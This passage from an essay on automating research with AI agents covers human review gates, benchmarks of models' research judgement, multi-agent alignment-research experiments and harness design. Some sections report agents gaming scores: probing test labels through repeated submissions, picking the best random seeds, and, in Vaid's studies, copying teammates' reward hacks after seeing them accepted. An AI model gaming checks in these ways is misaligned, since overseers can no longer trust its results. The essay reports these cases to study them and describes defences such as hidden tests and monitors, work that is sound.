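This is a sensible way to measure whether bad papers get out, but it does not measure how many good ones the system produces. At least 19 of the 100 HLER runs had a defect but were not counted as failures, and another 16 released defective papers. So at most 65 runs can have produced a sound paper, compared with 28 in the baseline. At least about a fifth of the papers HLER released were therefore defective, which is still far better than the baseline's 72%.

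The baseline had no way to stop a run. A single gate at the end that caught 78% of its defective papers would also have reduced its failures from 72 to 16 without improving any of the work. HLER did improve the work, raising the share of runs with credible identification from 31% to 65% and the share with a feasible question from 37% to 83%. The earlier gates and the fixed code must account for much of this improvement. A fairer test would give the baseline the same final gate, or count the sound papers each version produces for a given amount of human time, which Zhu and colleagues did not measure.

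For a team deciding whether to copy the system, a gate that stops a third of projects may be well worth having if a false finding would do serious harm, for example by misleading doctors. But if the team needs a finished study, a stopped run is only an early warning, and someone still has to find a better design.

### How much attention a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for dividing a researcher's attention between a gate on one piece and general supervision of the whole project. An agent produces n versions of a piece and the best one goes forward. More versions raise the expected quality of the best, but they also create a burden of comparing and integrating them, and attention at the gate reduces that burden. Let λ be the share of attention spent at the gate. The quality of the result, Q, is then

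log Q = constant + z(1 − λ) − χ n e^(−aλ)

Here a is how effective attention is at the gate, and z is how effective it is in general supervision. The parameter χ describes how much the versions vary in quality, and a high value means that they are similar. The second term on the right is the benefit of general supervision. The last term is the burden, which shrinks as the gate gets more attention. Quality is highest where moving a little more attention to the gate gains exactly as much as it loses elsewhere:

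λ* = ln(χ n a / z) / a

For example, if χ = 2, a = 3, z = 6 and there are five versions, the expression in brackets is 2 × 5 × 3 / 6 = 5. Since (ln 5) / 3 is about 0.54, the researcher should spend about 54% of their attention at the gate. Under the same assumptions, spending all of it there would reduce quality to about 28% of the best achievable level.

| Versions produced | Share of attention at the gate |
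|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% |

With only one version, the best choice in this example is no gate. A better gate can also need less attention. If a rises from 3 to 4, the share for five versions falls from 54% to 47%.

The formula is more useful for thinking about the problem than for setting a schedule. The values above are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, and the experiment did not vary the amount of attention. Some of the results also follow directly from the form chosen for the burden. For instance, under the formula, the gate should get more attention when the versions are more alike, which seems backwards if the gate is meant to find the good version.

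Familiarity does not appear in the formula, because unfamiliar work is assumed to lower quality by the same factor whatever the researcher does. The recommended split of attention is therefore the same for the Qing-dynasty registers as for UK Biobank. Zhu and colleagues suggest that familiar work also tends to have a lower χ, which would justify fewer gates, but that is a separate assumption. The most plausible practical lesson is that a gate is worth more where an agent offers many alternatives, such as a list of research questions, than where it returns one result that a program can test.

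### Could a model hold the gate?

The HLER experiment did not test a model making the lead researcher's decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to the first gate, the choice of what to study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Models then had to pick which proposal the experts preferred in each of 92 pairs.

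Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human experts. Most models did no better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, but did not consistently help the others. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each. The results suggest that the models' rapid progress in other areas has not carried over to this kind of judgement.

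Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its original question, although their instructions, like those of the human experts, warned against this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A team that uses a model to choose between proposals should therefore show it the proposals in both orders and leave out the original question.

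Models do much better when an experiment can show whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments, a fixed coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn measured efficiency by the computation needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, at roughly a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The plausible range for the efficiency estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the human level.

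The two benchmarks test different decisions. In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed, and a poor choice of experiment soon shows up in the score. In *TASTE* nobody runs the proposed research, so the only standard is what experts prefer, and a model might disagree with them and still be right. A model can probably choose the next experiment within a piece that has a reliable score, but there is much less evidence that it can decide which piece is worth doing.

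Another risk is that the model at the gate may judge whether a paper is convincing by the same standard as the agent that wrote it, and so approve the paper for the same reasons the agent wrote it that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it describes the failure that a gate should prevent.

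Models may be better suited to looking for critical problems in a paper than to writing full reviews. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a 2025 proposal by Zhang and Abernethy to use them as quality checkers in this way. In tests on withdrawn papers, the strongest reasoning models did best, though Zhang and Abernethy still recommended human oversight. A person can often confirm a reported error in a few minutes, but a model's overall approval includes nothing specific to verify.

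Work from better models still needs checking. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

### How far experts agree

The 77% for human experts in *TASTE* applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one expert had a strong and confident preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Before any discussion or selection, experts agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

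Even after discussion, agreement was only 49% across all levels of confidence. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where an expert reported strong confidence after the discussion. Agreement rose to 83% when the expert's two scores also differed by at least two points, but that left only about 20 comparisons. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion stage, which the models did not have.

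Human gates therefore have accuracy problems too. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and more time would probably have helped. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and another 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. Careful reading and a literature search can resolve those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. More time might not settle these disagreements, and some have no correct answer.

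Similarly, in the planning experiment by He and colleagues, few participants distrusted plans that contained known flaws, though the participants were not experts. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone to support the claim that combinations of people and machines underperform when the work is not divided well between them. The review's experiments predate today's agents, so it is mainly useful as history, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a person always improves a result.

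A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In the earlier example of a ten-piece project, a machine check that caught 80% of faulty results gave an 80% chance of success. If a person then catches 60% of the faults that the machine missed, the chance of success rises to 92%. If the person misses the same faults as the machine, perhaps because the text is fluent and the tests have passed, it stays at 80%. A team can measure how much the person's check adds by planting a few known errors in results that the machine has accepted and counting how many the person finds.

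### Questions that a gate can settle

Experts agree much more when the question is specific. The HLER reviewers answered yes-or-no questions about particular defects, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the 53% agreement between the *TASTE* experts would be about 0.06, and even the 77% on selected pairs would be only about 0.54. The comparison is rough because the tasks and experts were different, but it makes sense that people would agree more easily on whether a dataset contains a variable than on whether a project is promising.

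A gate should therefore ask for more than general approval. HLER's three gates could be divided as follows, although nobody has tested this version.

| Gate | What a program can test | What a model can look for | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether every variable exists and varies enough | Earlier studies that already answer the question | Whether the answer would be worth having |
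| Identification | Whether the groups followed parallel trends beforehand | Other events that could explain the effect | Whether the remaining assumptions are plausible |
| Publication | Whether every number matches the output and every reference exists | Claims that go beyond the estimates | Whether to take responsibility for the paper |

The programs should run first, so that people do not spend time on work that has already failed. In the insurance study, the lead researcher would have seen the failed test for parallel trends at the second gate, before any agent had written a draft that made the failure look less serious.

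## Sharing one research problem among several agents

When a person divides a project into pieces, every piece has to succeed. If several agents instead work on the same problem in parallel, one good result is enough. Suppose each line of research has a 20% chance of leading to a good method. Nine agents on nine unrelated lines will find at least one good method 87% of the time (1 − 0.8^9). If all nine follow the same line, the chance stays close to 20%. Parallel work is therefore worthwhile only if the agents try different approaches and their methods can be scored to separate good ones from bad.

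### A weak teacher for a strong model

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report an April 2026 experiment in which nine agents searched this way for a method of training a strong model when the only available supervisor is a weaker one. This is a problem in AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from them without seeing the correct answers.

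The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computation and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

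Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and scored 0.68. Several successful methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The comparison favours the agents because the two people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The people would also have worked only 112 hours between them, at eight hours a day. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply on a large scale than that each of their ideas was better.

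### Broad directions, fixed workflows and fixed ideas

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. One agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. A second team of nine agents had no directions and soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team improved more slowly than the first and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the human score.

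Wen and colleagues measured this convergence by having Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and the other three on a different family each, the figure drops to 1.4, and if all nine work on self-training, it drops to zero. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions and stayed high in the other. But there was only one team of each kind, on one dataset, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

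In development logs, agents did worse with a prescribed workflow than without one, though the researchers did not validate this at full scale. The workflow required agents to propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model fully and analyse the results, in that order. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went on to full training anyway, while agents without a workflow first ran a small experiment to test the assumption.

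Fixing the agents' ideas in advance worked much worse than giving them broad directions. Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas, but many were variations on self-training, and others sounded principled but didn't work. An agent that had chosen its own idea could have dropped it after the first bad results.

In both cases the agents were no longer free to react to what they found, as they would be with a broad direction. But a model wrote the specific ideas, so their failure is weak evidence about ideas written by people. The experiment also did not test whether a model could have written the nine broad directions, though a person could have written them in very little time.

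### Cheating on the score, and a failed transfer

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Because they could submit as often as they liked, they could find the correct label for a test question by changing their answer and seeing whether the score went up. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best on the test. In a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. In a coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, an agent ran the programs to check.

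None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found such tricks. But even legitimate methods had many chances to fit the test set, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best one works.

Wen and colleagues also tried two of the best methods on new tasks. One reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The other reached 0.75 in maths but made the coding results worse. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale with a method that had scored 0.78 in the original task, the result improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They tried only one method, with a crude way of reading the model's preferences, and suspect that a better implementation might have worked. They also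 found that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

People supplied the problem, the datasets, the metric, working code for the baselines and the nine directions, and they inspected the results for cheating. They chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Very little of their work went into dividing the research, and most went into building a check that would be hard to cheat over hundreds of hours of automated search, though the check still needed repairs.

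### Starting from human ideas

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) directly tested whether agents benefit from human ideas. They gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it behaved better. The copies shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard, and worked for up to 48 hours.

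The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, combining three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, instead of the 53% that an ordinary average would give. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitoring model compared the paper with the code. The researchers excluded the runs in which this monitoring found cheating, which were 2.4% of the 1,601 runs.

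According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem, and improved results on all ten hidden benchmarks. Transfer to a production model went better this time. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures cover only the ten problems in the study.

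For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differ only by random error, the top score will be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

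They then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. How widely the agents explored also did not correlate with how well they did.

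This weakens the April finding that different directions help, but the two experiments differed. The August agents used a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may already have contained the useful ideas. They could also abandon the human idea after a fair trial. Convergence also does little harm if the agents converge on something good. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents kept improving it. Assigning different directions is probably most useful when nobody yet knows which approach will work. Since vague directions take almost no effort to write, a team can include them without strong evidence that they help.

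### A planner, a discussion or no contact

In both Anthropic studies, every agent tackled the whole problem. Agents that divide a task among themselves need some form of coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a central planner divided the task and combined the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals, and the fourth combined a planner with discussion. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and roughly equal computing budgets.

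| Task | One agent | Central planner | Discussion among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis improved by 81% with a central planner because agents can research its parts separately, such as a company's filings, the news about it and its operations. In crafting, however, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. The central planner assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for the task. Independent agents did worst at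 crafting, with a success rate of 17%.

Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but there were exceptions. Discussion improved results on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and a planner worsened results on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally planned ones 4.4 times. They derive these figures from the extra text the agents produced, and the amplification did not significantly predict performance once they had controlled for other factors. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

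The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, and stronger agents succeed alone on many more tasks. The difference between separable and sequential tasks should last longer than any threshold because it depends on the work, not the model. In the planned teams, a model also decided how to divide the task. A person who knew Minecraft would probably not have divided the crafting at all.

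### Teams that organise themselves

A central planner has to divide the work before seeing the results. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) instead lets the agents form and change their own teams. Nine agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 discuss which directions look promising, divide into teams, and criticise each other's proposals before using computing time on them. They share a record of every experiment, including failures. If a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or close teams.

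Gao and colleagues compared this system with Autoresearch, a loop in which a single agent changes a program, tests it and keeps any improvement. Both had the same budget for experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the self-organised teams beat an average of 74.4% of the entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66.1% for the single agent. Results varied widely between tasks, with standard errors of 6 and 7 points, so some of this difference could be due to chance. When the task was to improve the training of a small language model, the teams needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. The teams used more tokens, because their discussions did not count towards the budget.

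The language-model task also tests whether agents should decide for themselves how to divide the work. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

| How the agents were divided | Best score |
|---|---|
| Teams set before the run, then fixed | 0.9833 |
| Teams formed by the agents, then fixed | 0.9806 |
| Teams copied from the full system, then fixed | 0.9794 |
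| Full system, with reorganisation (three runs) | 0.9777, 0.9780, 0.9795 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that reorganising during the run probably helps, because the score of 0.9777 with it is clearly better than 0.9794 without it, given that scores typically vary by 0.0007 by chance. But one of the three full runs ended at 0.9795, no better than the fixed copy of the same teams. The evidence against the teams set in advance is stronger, because their score is well outside the range of the full runs. However, it comes from one run, and an expert might have chosen different teams.

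Sharing results made a large difference in some tasks and almost none in others. Without any contact, the agents' score for predicting how cells communicate fell from 0.924 to 0.435. Their score for predicting whether a drug blocks a certain heart channel was 0.853 without contact, the same as the full system's average over three runs. Larger teams were not reliably better. Gao and colleagues tried teams of two, four, nine and fourteen agents on three tasks, and fourteen was never the best size. In one protein task, two agents scored 0.874, nine scored 0.670 and fourteen scored 0.506.

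### A human division in a telecom company

Researchers chose how to divide the work in a case study at Nokia Bell Labs. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) asked agents to build a search system that matches reports of network faults with documents that help resolve them. In the multi-agent version, they assigned one team of agents to the representation of the documents, another to the training data, and a third to the model and its settings. They did this because agents left to themselves mostly adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate.

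The best campaign nevertheless used a single agent, whose system ranked a correct document first for 34.3% of queries after 17 experiments. The five single-agent campaigns scored between 27% and 34%, while the three multi-agent campaigns scored between 20% and 27%, even though one of them ran 132 experiments. The company's best human-designed system reached 38%.

This gap can't be attributed to the human division, because the single agents started from a larger text model than the teams did, and agents of both kinds rarely replaced the model they were given. One of the three multi-agent campaigns ran only four experiments because its model had trouble launching the other agents. Min and colleagues say that the campaigns were not a controlled comparison. The study does suggest that dividing the search space isn't enough to produce good ideas, since the teams' discussions rarely led to anything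 beyond changes of settings.

In some campaigns, the documentation described three techniques used in the human-built system: combining several models, generating extra training data, and re-ranking the search results. No agent tried any of them. The researchers could have added them to the defined search space, but thought this would defeat the purpose of letting the agents discover a system. Someone who mainly wants a good system could write a separate assignment for re-ranking, with the agent's best search model as its input.

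The agents also needed more basic supervision because they stopped early, repeated experiments and left much of the computing capacity unused. A short script that restarted an agent whenever it stopped worked better than instructing it never to stop.

### When agents should not see each other's work

A shared record can spread bad methods as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

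When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record after the system had accepted it. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference could arise because certain problems make all the agents in a network more likely to cheat. But Vaid controlled what each agent saw in the smaller experiments, and their results leave little doubt that exposure to cheating makes agents cheat.

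Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Models also differ greatly in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), also found that cheating can lead a system to route more tasks to the agents that cheat, and that it can survive when the system combines or selects among several candidate answers.

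The wording of an assignment affects how often agents cheat, even when they can't see anyone else's work. When the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Only 4 of 68 did so when the instructions left this out. This is another reason to keep the final acceptance test hidden from the agent.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Honest agents should also be able to warn the others before work gets that label. After a warning that named the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record did not label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated when it did. An orchestrator could also keep rejected work out of the shared record, though nobody has yet tested whether this stops cheating from spreading.

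Dividing a project into separate pieces limits the damage in a similar way. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. A person who divides a project can let only accepted files and short notes pass between agents, whereas a shared forum exposes every agent to everything posted there.

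Agents also need to work separately when someone will use their agreement as evidence. If three agents analyse the same data and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time, although the agreement looks more convincing. An agent that has to reproduce a result should likewise receive the data and the question but not the first agent's code or answer.

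The cell-communication result suggests that separating the agents completely would waste effort in a search for new methods. A reasonable compromise is to let the agents develop their first ideas separately, then share failed experiments and any code that has passed a hidden test. pAI/MSc came to use a similar arrangement when its mathematics and experiment agents began to share blind spots.

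## How stronger models change what people need to prescribe

Developers often add structure to a project to compensate for the faults of a particular model. When a better model replaces it, some of that structure becomes unnecessary. The clearest evidence comes from developers who tried the same kind of structure on successive models and had to decide what to keep.

### An application builder on three models

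In March 2026, Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* described an engineer's work on getting Claude to build complete web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. An earlier harness had used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. That harness therefore cleared the context between sessions and started a fresh agent with written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer removed the resets and ran the whole build in one session, with automatic summaries of older context.

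The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded the prompt into a product specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, each covering one feature. An evaluator operated the running application in a browser, as a user would, and sent a sprint back if it fell short on product depth, functionality, visual design or code quality. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what to build and how to test it. The engineer set the roles and the rule of one feature at a time, but models wrote the specification and the agreements, so models did most of the decomposition.

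The engineer then asked this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. A later version of the harness, without sprints, used Opus 4.6 to build a music production program.

| Version | Application | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, sprints and evaluator, Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 6 hours | $200 |
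| Planner and evaluator, Opus 4.6 | Music program | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The single agent's game maker looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The full harness planned 16 features in ten sprints, and the games from its game maker worked, with minor flaws. The third sprint had 27 test criteria. Among other faults, the evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the drag started and ended.

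Before Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer had tried cutting the harness back drastically, but that version performed worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time, starting with the sprints. Without them, Opus 4.6 worked coherently on the music program for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but had it test the whole application after each round of building. The evaluator found in the first round that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the second that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

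The planner cost 46 cents and the three evaluations about $10. The generator's second and third rounds, which reworked its output in response to the evaluator's reports, cost $43, about a third of the total.

The two harness versions built different applications, so the difference in price does not show how much dropping the sprints saved. The post reports one run of each version, judged by the engineer, and no run of Opus 4.6 working alone. If a change to the harness raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, a standard test would need about 58 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At $125 a run, the 116 runs would cost about $14,500. The reasons for keeping or removing each part therefore rest on an experienced developer's judgement rather than on measured effects.

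The post's general principle is that every part of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later post, adds that such assumptions go stale as models improve. Its example is the context resets, which were "dead weight" on Opus 4.5 because they added time and cost to address a problem the model no longer had.

### A fixed procedure for repairing software

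Software repair shows a similar change over a longer period. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presented a program that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to fix bugs through a fixed series of steps, so the model never chose what to do next. The model first picked suspicious files, then the relevant classes and functions in them, and then the places to edit. It repeated the last step four times and proposed ten patches for each set of places. It also wrote tests to reproduce the reported bug. The program ran these tests and the project's existing ones, then selected the most common patch among those that did best.

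Xia and colleagues gave three reasons for this: models of the time often misused tools, got lost when choosing their own actions over 30 or 40 turns, and were bad at filtering out misleading feedback. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports from open-source software, Agentless fixed 32% at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, which let the same model choose its own actions, fixed 18% at $2.53. Agentless beat every open-source agent in the comparison, but some commercial systems did better, and the best fixed 43%.

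The fixed order alone did not produce this lead. When Agentless chose among its patches by majority vote, without running tests, it fixed 77 bugs instead of 96. AutoCodeRover-v2, which gave the same model more freedom, fixed 92. The narrow steps did help GPT-4o find the right code. When it went straight from whole files to the places to edit, it included the correct location in 47% of cases instead of 51%, at three times the cost.

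Better models with much simpler harnesses later overtook Agentless. SWE-agent's developers put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces in 2024, but much of this is no longer needed, according to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. Their new agent has only a shell, in which it types commands of its own choice, and the agent itself is about 100 lines of code. It solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems that people have checked for quality. That figure isn't directly comparable with Agentless's 32%, because the problems and models differ, but it shows that a capable model can do well without a fixed order of steps. SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard that runs every model in this minimal harness, so that differences in score come from the models.

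Agentless remains useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, uses a version in which the model finds the relevant files and then goes directly to the repair. Within a year and a half, the intermediate steps that had helped GPT-4o were gone, which left the model more capacity for the repair, but the tests and the majority vote remained. As with Anthropic's harness, developers removed instructions about how to work and kept the checks on the result.

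### How fast the pieces can grow

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly a division becomes unnecessary. An agent's chance of completing a piece depends on the piece's length relative to the horizon. A project that now needs n equal pieces will therefore fit into one piece, at the same reliability per piece, when the horizon is n times as long. If the horizon doubles every d months, this takes

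d × log₂ n months

METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, work that now has to be split into nine pieces could be given to a model as one task in about 11 months. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) used an older estimate of seven months, which would double the wait.

| Pieces needed now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
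|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 9 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 27 | 17 months | 33 months |

For example, an agent with a 27-hour horizon now completes a 27-hour project half the time and a three-hour piece of it 92.6% of the time. Eleven months later, its successor would complete the whole project 92.6% of the time.

The calculation works even if the failure rate isn't constant, as long as the newer models have the same k as the old ones. Ord's revised formula also depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so if both become nine times as long, the success rate stays the same.

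Teams that need high reliability will have to keep sub-tasks small for longer than teams that can tolerate more failures. If an agent's failure rate is constant and its horizon h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it will succeed with probability r on sub-tasks of length h × log₂(1/r). A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours in a year.

| Required success rate per piece | Longest piece now | Longest piece in a year |
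|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 270 hours |
| 90% | 4 hours | 41 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 hours |

The last row is the least certain, given Ord's warning about estimates at 99% reliability.

These horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, and models may improve more slowly on tasks without them. Developers can train a model on work that a program can score, as *Nemotron-Cascade* does with software repair, but they have no such score for a research question. Some mistakes in choosing a question also have little to do with the length of the project, since an agent can pick a useless question in a minute and then carry out the study perfectly.

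Suppose one project in ten pursues the wrong question, and better models don't change that. A single agent with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed at a 27-hour project 45% of the time. After 11 months it would succeed 83% of the time, and a year later 89%, but its success rate could never exceed 90%. In practice, such mistakes may also become less common, though probably not as fast as the horizon grows, because most models judged research proposals poorly in *TASTE*.

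Lu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their field. They expect longer horizons to solve many problems with implementation and debugging, but say in their supplement that scaling current methods will not be enough for scientific judgement, such as knowing whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

### Research with and without a template

Two versions of The AI Scientist make a useful comparison. The first, presented in *The AI Scientist* (2024), started from a code template written by people, which was a small working experiment on one topic. One template trained a small language model, for example, and another studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. The system proposed changes to this code, ran up to five experiments in sequence and wrote a paper.

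Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it turned 81 of 154 ideas on three topics into complete papers, according to the supplement, at about $10–15 each. Most of the papers were weak. Their average scores from an automated reviewer ranged from 2.9 to 3.4 across the three topics, on a ten-point scale where 5 is a borderline accept.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) removed the templates used in the first version, because someone had to write a new one for every topic. The second version starts from a broad theme, writes its own code and explores several variants of an experiment in parallel. It still follows a fixed sequence of four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. The first stage ends when the prototype runs, and the second when training is stable on at least two datasets. When a stage ends, a model chooses which variant to carry into the next.

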